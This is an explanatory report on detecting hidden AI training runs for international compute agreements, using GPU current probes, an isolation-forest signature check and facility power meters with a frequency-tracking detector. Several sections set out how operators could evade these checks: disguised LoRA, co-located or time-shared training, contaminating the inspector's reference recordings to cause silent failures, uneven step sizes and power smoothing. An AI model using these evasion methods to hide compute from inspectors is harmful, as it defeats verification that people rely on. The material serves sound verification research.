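Disguises slow the training down. Gargiulo and Kulp compared how many tokens of real training data the GPU processed per second with each disguise and with honest full fine-tuning of the same model. On the four models for which they report the figures, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Disguised LoRA, the hardest to detect, was 34% to 69% slower than full fine-tuning. The slowdown would be larger compared with undisguised LoRA, which is much faster than full fine-tuning.

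The overhead might deter a company that competes on speed, but it is less likely to stop a government that has spare chips or can wait. If an operator mixes training with inference that serves paying customers, its real loss is smaller than the reported figures. Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguises would be too expensive for the largest training runs, but they left measuring the overhead of their most successful disguises to future work.

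LoRA is also far less flexible than full training, which makes it less useful to someone trying to hide a major training run. Hidden LoRA is therefore less of a threat than hidden full training to an agreement that aims to stop anyone from training a new, more powerful model from scratch, and the probe detected the full training it was tested on almost every time. An agreement that also restricts customising existing models would require inspectors to detect LoRA, which is harder.

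### Chatbots, bigger models and other chips

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only the forward pass on a batch of text, which resembles prefill. They leave out generating answers, which is most of what a chatbot does. Using only the forward pass made the test harder in one way, since a forward pass alone looks very similar to part of a training step. But it leaves open how often the probe would mistake a working chatbot for a training run.

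The omission matters because memory speed also limits decoding, as Rahman and Tajdari found when they measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. A chip that switches from reading a prompt to writing an answer might therefore produce a quiet, low-frequency stretch that resembles an optimizer update. Decoding usually lasts much longer than an update, so a detector could probably learn to tell them apart, but it would need recordings of real chatbots. The telemetry study included text generation, but Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once, as busy data centres do all day, among the gaps in their own data.

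The probe study's training recordings also made detection easier. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that each contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three models, they shortened the gradient accumulation so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. If a training run had longer cycles, some five-second recordings would contain no update. An inspector could solve this by recording for longer, as a permanently installed sensor would anyway.

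All 1,610 traces came from one H200 card. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged that telemetry classifiers carry over to new types of GPU, but those classifiers did well only when trained on several types or on a similar chip. A different card may have different power circuitry, which could change the current in the cable even when the computation is the same. They would need recordings from other cards, including other H200s, to find out whether their results carry over.

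The models were also small enough to train on a single GPU. In the biggest training runs, thousands of GPUs pause to exchange results. These pauses might make training easier to recognise, or they might look like optimizer updates and confuse the detector. The probe study has no recordings to settle this. Rahman and Tajdari trained models across as many as eight GPUs in one machine, and their classifier caught at least 99.6% of this training even when they disguised it. They attribute this to the distinctive traffic over the fast links between GPUs. None of their nine readings measures that traffic directly, so the classifier must have picked up its effects on other readings, such as power draw.

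Gargiulo and Kulp compare their result on disguised LoRA with the 43% in the telemetry study and suggest that the faster probe makes such disguises much harder. The comparison favours the probe, because Rahman and Tajdari's operator had studied the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises don't appear to have been tuned against theirs. Recording speed also may not be the main reason for the difference. The probe detector did nearly as well on honest work with 256 times fewer readings, and the telemetry classifier was 98% accurate even on five-second windows. To find out how much speed matters, researchers could repeat the test with fewer readings on the disguised recordings, or run the same disguises on the same GPU with both kinds of sensor.

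The difference between training and inference may become less useful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning and heavy computation during inference are both becoming more powerful. A perfectly accurate detector could therefore still miss the computation that a government cares about. The signals of training and inference may also become harder to separate as the two kinds of work grow more alike, according to the same paper.

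### Learning from training alone

A detector doesn't necessarily need examples of inference to recognise training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used a one-class method, which learns what one kind of work looks like and measures how far other recordings are from it. The researchers trained the method only on rapid power readings from a single GPU's telemetry, taken during the training of Llama language models.

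Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama recordings. Inference was further away, as was training ResNet-50, an image classifier. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, was near the boundary.

The method therefore recognises the pattern of training a particular kind of language model, not training in general. This could suit an agreement that covers only large language models, but it might miss an operator training something else. If an inspector trained the method on an operator's permitted work instead, it could serve as a signature check.

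## Can an inspector check declared work without examples of cheating?

The signature check flags anything that departs from a recording of the operator's permitted work, so the inspector does not have to guess how the operator might disguise training. Kimpson tested the idea in November 2026 by recording 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 NVL.

In the experiment, the operator declares that the GPU only serves one language model. The GPU may therefore generate text (decode), read prompts (prefill) or sit idle. The model has 168 million weights, less than one-twentieth the size of the smallest model that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded.

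Kimpson then hid training in this work. In time-sharing, the GPU alternated between training and inference. In co-location, training ran as a second program beside the inference, and the GPU's driver switched between the two. In other runs, Kimpson made the timing of the training steps irregular or lowered the GPU's power limit.

Kimpson recorded continuously instead of in separate five-second traces, because a real operator could start and stop hidden training at any moment during hours of ordinary work.

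### Learning only what is permitted

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson then fitted a one-class model to the features from declared work, without using any examples of training workloads.

The model is an isolation forest. Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, explains that anomalies are easy to separate because they are few and different from the other data. To build each tree, the computer picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random point between its lowest and highest values. It splits each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual points tend to be alone after only a few splits.

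Suppose there is only one feature and five windows have the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30. The first cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30, so it has an 85% chance of falling above 13 and isolating 30 immediately. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives a formula for the average number of cuts with a single feature. In this example, isolating 30 takes 1.2 cuts on average and isolating 11 takes 3.4.

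The forest turns the number of cuts into a score:

score = 2^(−h / c)

h is a window's average number of cuts across all 500 trees, and c is the typical number for a tree of that size. A window's score is 0.5 if it takes the typical number of cuts and closer to 1 if it takes fewer. Kimpson used the standard settings, under which each tree contains 256 windows and c is about 10.2.

The check still uses some knowledge of training, because Gargiulo and Kulp chose the original features to separate training from inference. The features might work less well on other kinds of undeclared work, although the non-AI programs in the experiment also stood out clearly.

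### From a score to an alarm

An inspector has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of 340 windows of declared work exceeded. Half of the windows were decode and half were idle, and all were recorded on a different day from the forest's training data. A forest usually scores its training data as more normal than new data, so a threshold based on that data would probably be too strict. A window that scores above 0.629 takes fewer than about seven cuts to isolate.

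One flagged window doesn't set off an alarm. An alarm starts when the check has flagged three of the last five windows, and it ends after five unflagged windows in a row. A new window starts every second, so neighbouring windows overlap by four seconds. In this invented sequence, the alarm starts at window 5 and ends at window 12:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
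| Flagged? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Flags in last five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

If the check flagged 5% of windows at random, a given group of five would contain three or more flags only about 0.1% of the time. But overlapping windows share most of their signal, so false flags come in clusters and the rule lets through more false alarms than that.

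### What the check caught

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows in every other group of disguises.

To test it as a continuous monitor, Kimpson placed 192 bursts of time-shared training inside declared inference on a separate test day. The bursts lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began, probably because of the burst before. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between bursts. When a burst set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

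The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text (decode) for less than half an hour. No false alarm occurred during decode, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no prefill. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a GPU that is busy answering users.

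Detection didn't depend on the exact threshold or alarm rule. The monitor still found all 188 bursts when Kimpson set the threshold so that from 1% to 10% of the calibration windows exceeded it, and when the alarm rule varied from two of three windows to five of five.

The co-location result is less certain because it comes from three runs that Kimpson recorded while developing the method, and the monitoring test included no co-located training. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The run that came closest to escaping detection was a co-located one in which neither program ever paused. Its lowest score was 0.658, and a different sample of calibration windows could have raised the threshold to 0.641. An operator who could study the detector might get a score below the threshold, but Kimpson tested no disguises adapted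 to the detector. Kimpson also didn't test LoRA training diluted with inference, the disguise that most often escaped earlier detectors.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The check relies on two sets of reference recordings, one to build the forest and one to set the threshold. A mistake in either set can cause what Kimpson calls a loud failure or a silent one. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the inspector can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

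Leaving a workload out of both parts causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson used only decode as the reference, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

An inspector might try to stop those alarms by adding idle recordings to the threshold set without rebuilding the forest. The forest still scores idle recordings as unusual, and those high scores raise the threshold above the scores for training as well.

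| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Co-located training flagged | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | Almost constant during idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | None |

With the highest threshold, the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. It also stopped flagging prefill, which was still missing from the forest, so its alarms no longer revealed that omission.

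An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspector records. Kimpson simulated this by adding windows of ordinary training to the 340 that set the threshold. When he added 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training, their scores filled the top 5% of the 358, so the threshold fell among them. The check then flagged no windows from the co-located run that had been hardest to detect.

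The forest can also miss training if the data it learns from includes some. When Kimpson added 50 training windows to that data, about 7% of the total, the forest flagged no full fine-tuning but still flagged all LoRA training. Hiding the hardest co-located run this way required a share of about 60%.

This could be a problem even if the operator is honest. If an agreement allows small training runs and bans large ones, the reference has to include the small runs, and the forest may then accept large ones too. The check is better suited to chips that the operator has declared for inference only.

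An inspector can check for silent failures by running known training on the GPU and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one with the threshold of 0.786 flagged only 0.17%, so a single test would have revealed the failure. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training and missed all of the co-located run, so passing the test shows only that the monitor can catch training about as conspicuous as the sample.

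An inspector can build the check without examples of cheating but still needs good ones to test it. To be useful, the training runs used in the test have to resemble the declared work as closely as a cheat's training would.

The verifier also has to control the recording. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness it under conditions where the operator can't train, record on several days, and set aside some declared work to test for false alarms. The experiment used only honest recordings, so it didn't test whether an inspector could keep 90 seconds of training out of a reference recorded on a rival's hardware.

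### How long a signature lasts

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* left open how stable signatures would be over time. Kimpson's recordings covered only five days. Across five decode runs, the check flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first window of a run. Three of those runs were part of the reference, which made the test easier, but the check flagged only 0.6% of windows in the other two.

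The check was less stable on idle, flagging 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The recording equipment may be partly responsible, because it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, which distort the recording. While the GPU was idle, this distortion could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. Idle also had the higher scores in the recordings used to set the threshold, so equipment noise could affect how much training the check catches.

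A reference from a single day didn't work well on other days. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of decode each, and on average they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run.

One forest accepted decode, prefill and idle, so an inspector can use a single detector for all three but needs a recording of each. When the reference left out prefill, the check flagged all the prefill, even though the same model was running.

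### How a classifier compares

Kimpson also trained versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. The table compares them with the signature check on the hardest co-located run.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Decode wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with disguises | Declared work, training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
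| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier trained on separate recordings | Recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0% |

The classifiers that had seen the declared work did almost as well as the signature check, but they learned from the same GPU that they later monitored, an advantage inspectors might not have. The version with disguises was also less reliable against training with irregular timing, and in one run it caught only 76% of windows. Its threshold was fragile too, because almost all the calibration windows scored exactly zero. This set the threshold at zero, so a vote for training from one of 500 trees was enough to flag a window.

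The classifier trained on separate recordings from the same GPU and probe still missed almost all the hidden training and wrongly flagged every prefill window from the development recordings.

Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of the classifier, one ordinary and one hardened against disguises, from Gargiulo and Kulp's data, which contained no text generation. Neither version mistook decode for training. The hardened version caught all three co-located runs but flagged 100% of prefill as training. The ordinary version flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed the hardest co-located run completely. The rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original data, compared with the published 97%, so some of the errors may come from differences in equipment and features.

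The signature monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. The classifier raised no alarm, which was also correct because it checks only for training.

A signature alarm doesn't show that anyone trained a model, even when the GPU does run training code. The check flagged every window of a run that executed training code but discarded each update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

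### From one chip to a fleet

The silent failures probably extend to much larger systems. They follow from how the threshold and the forest work, so inspectors should expect them with any model on any chip. The detection rates are harder to generalize. Kimpson counted only windows that contained at least one complete training step, which was possible because the model was small. Scher and Thiergart calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds per training step, so no five-second window could contain a complete one. An inspector monitoring such a run would need longer windows, which Kimpson didn't test.

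A reference recorded on one GPU may not work for another. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified individual GPUs by their hardware characteristics with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If similar differences appear in the supply current, inspectors might have to record a reference for every chip. That would undermine Baker and colleagues' proposal to record the reference on the verifier's own hardware.

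Changing workloads have caused trouble for similar methods elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists the difficulties Sommer and Paxson found in using machine learning to detect network intruders, including the enormous variety of normal behaviour and the serious consequences of errors. *ShadowScope* (2025), a study of GPU security monitoring, reports that checking programs against a recorded reference is fragile, sensitive to interference and hard to scale across workloads with different scheduling.

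Kimpson argues that an agreement can define what is normal by requiring the operator to declare every workload. But recording them all would take time. Kimpson recorded the decode reference in three runs of about 14 minutes each, on three different days. Recording both decode and prefill this way for an operator serving 50 models would take about 72 hours of GPU time. Because a reference has to span several days, each new model would have to wait that long or set off the alarm while it runs.

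A larger reference might also weaken the check. Each new workload widens the range of signals the forest accepts, and the gap between declared work and the hardest hidden training was already small with three workloads. Kimpson didn't test how detection changes as the number of declared workloads grows.

At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm from a mostly idle GPU, so it could be far too high or too low for a working data centre. But even a rate 100 times lower would give inspectors about 270 false alarms a day to investigate.

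Inspectors would need staff to handle false alarms, and an honest operator might have to explain its work, show inspectors its code or delay a new product. Both sides would therefore be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, but a raised threshold caused the monitor in the experiment to miss all the hidden training. An operator planning to cheat might welcome false alarms, because inspectors who see hundreds of harmless ones may stop looking closely.

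Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by accepting slower detection. A large training run lasts for weeks on thousands of chips, so they could investigate only alarms that lasted for hours or appeared on many GPUs at once. But a routine software update could also set off a long, widespread alarm, which would continue until inspectors had recorded the new software.

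## Can a facility power meter reveal a large training run?

With a single power meter on a building's electricity supply, inspectors would not need to fit a sensor to every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation whether such a meter could reveal a large training run by its iteration cadence, the regular beat that appears when thousands of GPUs train one model together.

### Why training has a beat and inference doesn't

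A training run's power draw rises and falls with each training step, often about once a second. The GPUs draw close to full power while they compute and less while they exchange results, when most of their arithmetic circuits are idle.

These swings add up because they happen at the same time. If 10,000 GPUs each draw 200 watts less while they communicate, and all do so together, the site's power falls by 2 megawatts (MW). If each GPU dipped at its own random moment, most of the dips would cancel out. The total would typically vary by about 1% as much, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs.

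*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing in grid demand for 100,000 H100s. Each GPU drops from 700 watts to about 100, and the power supplies are 90% efficient, so the swing is 600 / 0.9 = 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 MW for the cluster. This assumes that the GPUs fall to idle power while communicating. If they draw only 30% less, the swing is about a third as large.

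A power trace that jumps between two levels contains a wave at the frequency of the beat and weaker waves at multiples of it. If the high-power phase takes up a fraction d of each cycle, the size of the main wave is:

amplitude = (2 × swing / π) × sin(π × d)

With a swing of 66.7 MW and d = 0.8, the wave that a detector searches for when looking for the beat has an amplitude of about 25 MW.

Inference also causes large swings in power, but they follow users' requests. Chatbot software normally uses continuous batching, which adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) measured an H100 running a small Llama model and found that each large change in power coincided with a request arriving or finishing. A GPU draws 80% to 90% of its rated power while it processes a prompt and 40% to 60% while it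 generates an answer. Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths, so the power changes have no steady rhythm. Inference may also run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which makes the fluctuations smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

### What engineers have measured

Most of the evidence comes from engineers who worry that swings in power draw could damage the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes large swings in training jobs that use tens of thousands of GPUs.

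*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports the same problem at a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When one training job occupies most of the cluster, the power swings of individual GPUs add up to swings in the power of the whole site. The GPUs peak milliseconds apart, which does little to smooth a cycle that lasts a second.

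On a smaller scale, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded power ten times a second while customising a Llama model on between 2 and 16 servers, each with four H100s. The size of the fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, whereas independent fluctuations would have grown only 2.8 times over that eightfold increase. However, the measurement covered the whole job, including model loading and pauses for evaluation, so it doesn't isolate the beat.

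*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power when the GPUs synchronise, whereas most of the other papers describe a dip. Either pattern repeats at every training step, so a detector that looks for repetition should work in both cases. The same paper points out that if an operator splits a run among several sites, the power at every site follows the same timing, so inspectors with meters at several sites could look for matching cycles.

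Almost no power data from full-size sites is public, because operators treat it as a trade secret. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't confirm the signatures of real facilities without this data. Kimpson and colleagues therefore had to simulate their data centre.

### Following a beat that wanders

Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether AI data centres could destabilise the grid. Its figures come from published measurements. In the model, training repeats a cycle of computation and communication 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during communication.

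In each simulated data centre, one main job, either a large training run or inference, accounts for 90% of the peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest, so the detector has to distinguish the large run's periodic power swings from several weaker ones that are always present. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote one and deliberately made its power fluctuations stronger than those of training.

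Training runs are harder to detect on a power meter because their steps vary in length. Steps of equal length would produce a sharp, easily detected peak at one frequency in the power readings. But every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. These changes in speed spread the peak over many frequencies, which makes it hard to distinguish from the background.

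To follow the moving beat, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. They first make a spectrogram, a grid of how strong each frequency is at each moment. They cut a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculate the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second in each frame. They then divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the natural logarithm, so 0 means the median strength and 3 means about 20 times the median.

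The second step is to find the best path through the grid, moving from left to right and choosing one frequency in each frame. A path earns the value of every cell it passes through and pays a penalty of 1 for each row it moves up or down between frames. Its score is:

V = (sum of cell values − number of rows moved) / number of frames

Here is an invented grid with four frames and four frequencies:

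| Cycles per second | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **2.8** | **2.6** |
| 0.9375 | 0.3 | **2.7** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8750 | **3.0** | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The best path, in bold, totals 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.8 + 2.6 = 11.1. Subtracting a penalty of 2 for moving up two rows leaves 9.1 and a score of about 2.3. Choosing the strongest cell in every frame gives a total of 11.4, but that path drops to the stray 3.1 in frame 3 and climbs back up, so its penalty is 4 and it ends with only 7.4. Staying in one row throughout gives at most 7.1.

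A five-minute trace has 23³⁶, or about 10⁴⁹, possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly by keeping only the best path to each cell. In frame 3 of the example, the best path to the stray 3.1 has a total of 6.8, ahead of 6.5 for the best path to the 2.8. In frame 4, the algorithm compares the ways of reaching the 2.6. Moving there from the stray cell subtracts 2, which leaves 4.8, while moving from the 2.8 subtracts nothing and leaves 6.5. The algorithm keeps the path through the 2.8 and discards the other. Each new frame needs only 23 × 23 = 529 such comparisons.

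Every trace has a best path, even one from pure inference, where the path follows random fluctuations. The detector therefore declares training only if the score is above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of the simulated inference traces exceeded it. In their examples, the threshold was about 0.91 and an inference trace scored 0.73.

When the beat was steady, the Viterbi tracker detected every training run, and a test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98%. The fixed-frequency test detected 59% when the beat typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second, and 23% at 0.4. The tracker still detected every run at 0.4, and 96% at 1.5, the largest drift. A benchmark test that used the average spectra of training and inference, which no inspector would know, also detected every run. Each detection rate comes from 200 simulated training traces. The 1% false-alarm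 rate is approximate because the threshold was set from 200 inference traces, only two of which could exceed it.

The tracker's frequency range may be too narrow. The *Pre-Dispatch* paper reports measured power swings that repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B, which would give a beat of 0.16 cycles a second, about half the lowest frequency the tracker searches. The weaker waves at multiples of the beat would fall inside the range, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether the tracker could find a run from those alone. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the beat would then have more time to wander within each frame.

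### The slowest meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues' standard meter takes 20 readings a second, but the tracker worked almost as well with two. With one reading a second, the tracker detected only 33% of training runs, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

Half of the beats in the simulation were faster than one cycle a second, the limit of what a meter taking two readings a second can measure correctly. The tracker still found them because they appear in the readings at a false, lower frequency. For example, a beat of 1.2 cycles a second appears as 0.8. Many meters filter out fast changes before taking a reading, which would remove these beats, so a meter of that kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to detect them.

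The same effect could create a false beat. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second that Dominion, a US electricity company, saw coming from an area with many data centres. It lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record this oscillation at 0.7 cycles a second, in the middle of the tracker's range. One taking ten readings a second would record it at 4.7, well outside the range. An inspector should therefore probably buy a meter that takes readings faster than the minimum rate.

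The meter also must not average over too long a period. Suppose that a site draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, over and over. Any one-second stretch contains exactly one full cycle, wherever it starts, so a meter that averages over one second always reads:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW

The beat has disappeared completely. A meter that averages over half a second reads 100 MW at the highest point and 82 MW at the lowest, which preserves more than half of the swing. In general, averaging over a period of τ seconds reduces a wave with f cycles a second to this fraction of its size:

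|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

Averaging power readings over half a second leaves 0.64 of the amplitude of a beat that repeats once a second, and averaging over one second leaves none. The tracker caught 94% of training runs with half-second averaging. With one-second averaging, it could still find some beats faster or slower than one a second, and it caught 32% of runs.

Existing equipment may not measure power often enough to reveal a training run. At Meta's data centre, the power supplies in each rack report average power over one second, and the monitoring system records it only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues used an oscilloscope to check these readings against the actual power, but say this isn't practical for the whole site. An inspector would need to install a suitable meter even if the operator offered its own records.

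### When the operator hides the beat

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows exactly how the detector works, including its threshold, but can't tamper with the meter. They simulate eight ways of hiding a training run. Some disturb the timing of the training steps or vary the work done in each, and others change the frequency or shape of the power swings or mix the run with other work.

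Seven of the eight methods could hide many runs from fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker still caught at least 95% of the training traces in 43 of the 46 settings tried across all eight. Making the timing irregular hid at most 24% of traces and made training take about 2.6 times as long.

Varying the amount of work in each step was the exception. One version hid 55% of five-minute windows from the tracker and another hid 73%, both without slowing the GPUs. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of the second version from 28% to 36%.

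But uneven steps make training less efficient, because a step that uses more data makes less progress per example. A common approximation is:

progress = B / (B + N)

A training step makes B/(B + N) units of progress, where B is the amount of data in the step and N depends on how much the examples disagree about how to change the weights. In Kimpson and colleagues' test model, N was about 14 small batches. Two steps of 8 batches make 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.73 units of progress in total, after rounding. Steps of 4 and 12 batches use the same amount of data but make 0.22 + 0.46 = 0.68, which is 6% less. This shortfall grows as the steps become more uneven.

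Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computation by training a language model with 30 million weights on one A100. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss, the measure of a model's error. The version that hid 73% needed only 93% more, so an operator would choose that one. Adjusting the training settings to suit it reduced the extra computation to 81%. The model was thousands of times smaller than those an agreement would probably restrict, so the extra computation needed at full scale is unknown.

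A large run lasts for weeks, and the verifier can combine many five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues calculate a p-value for each window, which is the share of inference windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a number called an e-value:

e = 1 / (2 × √p)

A window with p = 0.01, which only 1% of inference windows can match, has an e-value of 5, and an ordinary window with p = 0.5 has an e-value of 0.71. The verifier multiplies the e-values over the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. A long series of ordinary windows lowers the product.

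A day has 288 five-minute windows, so judging each one separately with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The combined test keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches, provided that the windows are independent. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. A real site's false alarms might cluster, for example if the same unusual job ran for weeks.

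The combined test caught every run of the 55% version within six hours. It caught 44% of the runs of the 73% version within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the runs it missed had a beat between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second. Watching for longer would catch few of them, because the product didn't grow on average for 25 of the 200 runs. An operator who knew this could choose a beat in that range, so the test may catch fewer than 87% of such an operator's runs within a day.

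### Other loads with a beat

The tracker looks for a regular rhythm in the power, and training is not the only thing that has one. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that train no model:

- a program that performs full training steps but discards every update
- a program that calculates the updates but never applies them
- a non-AI program that repeats a cycle like that of training
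- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
- inference on requests that arrive at regular intervals

Three classifiers either combined the tracker's score with other features or learned from the shape of the trace. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. A better detector wouldn't help, because any detector has to give the same answer for two loads that produce the same trace.

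The first two loads matter less, because an operator has no reason to imitate the activity it is trying to hide. The others could put an honest operator under suspicion. Companies often process large batches of text offline, for example to evaluate a model, and these jobs can repeat at regular intervals. The A100's power management also made its power draw rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever its workload varied. In a large cluster, each card's controller would probably do this independently, so the combined fluctuation should be weak next to that of a training run.

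Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of frequencies at which their instruments produce false signals. Inspectors could keep a similar list for each data centre, but an operator who saw it could shift the power fluctuations from its training to one of the listed frequencies.

The tracker could also miss asynchronous training, which lacks a strict rhythm because the GPUs don't all wait for each other at every step. Kimpson and colleagues leave out runs that abandon synchronisation completely, but they simulated one loosely synchronised run, which the three classifiers caught in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier would also have to estimate how much computation a detected run used to tell whether it was permitted.

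### Smoothing the power for the grid

Operators already have a reason, unrelated to inspectors, to remove the beat. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden change in demand, and repeated swings can damage equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed rules for connecting data centres to the grid that would limit how much their demand may oscillate. If those rules take effect, a site that trains large models may have to remove the beat from the power it draws from the grid, so a meter at the grid connection would not detect it.

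One way to remove the pulses is to keep the GPUs busy when they would otherwise be waiting. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a program that runs useless calculations in the background on every GPU during the dips. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and stops when the real work needs the chip. They report that it completely removed the pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster and slowed the training by less than 3%.

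Kimpson and colleagues found that filling in the dips hid nothing from the tracker at any strength they simulated, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Meta. The tracker can find a ripple too small to see on a graph, so some of the beat may have survived at Meta. The small training runs in the simulated data centre also kept their own beats, which might stand out more once the main job's power is flat. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on power data from a real smoothed cluster.

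The other way to smooth the power draw is to store energy. A battery or a bank of capacitors charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies a steady amount. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that does this inside a rack without changing the training software. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a commercial rack that combines energy storage with power limits and useless work on the GPUs. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) argues that software smoothing is too slow to handle some electrical faults and can only supplement other measures. Operators will therefore probably install hardware as well.

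Kimpson and colleagues didn't model energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal. Such storage would not slow the training, although the operator would have to pay for the equipment and for the energy lost in each cycle.

The verifier could put the meter between the energy store and the GPUs, where the periodic power swings are still present, or meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. An agreement might also ban large stores at sites declared for inference only, since inference causes smaller swings and gives the operator less reason to install one.

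But if the store is inside the rack, the meter has to go there too. Meta's data centre has 36 GPUs in each rack, so an inspector would need about 2,300 meters to cover all 83,000 GPUs.

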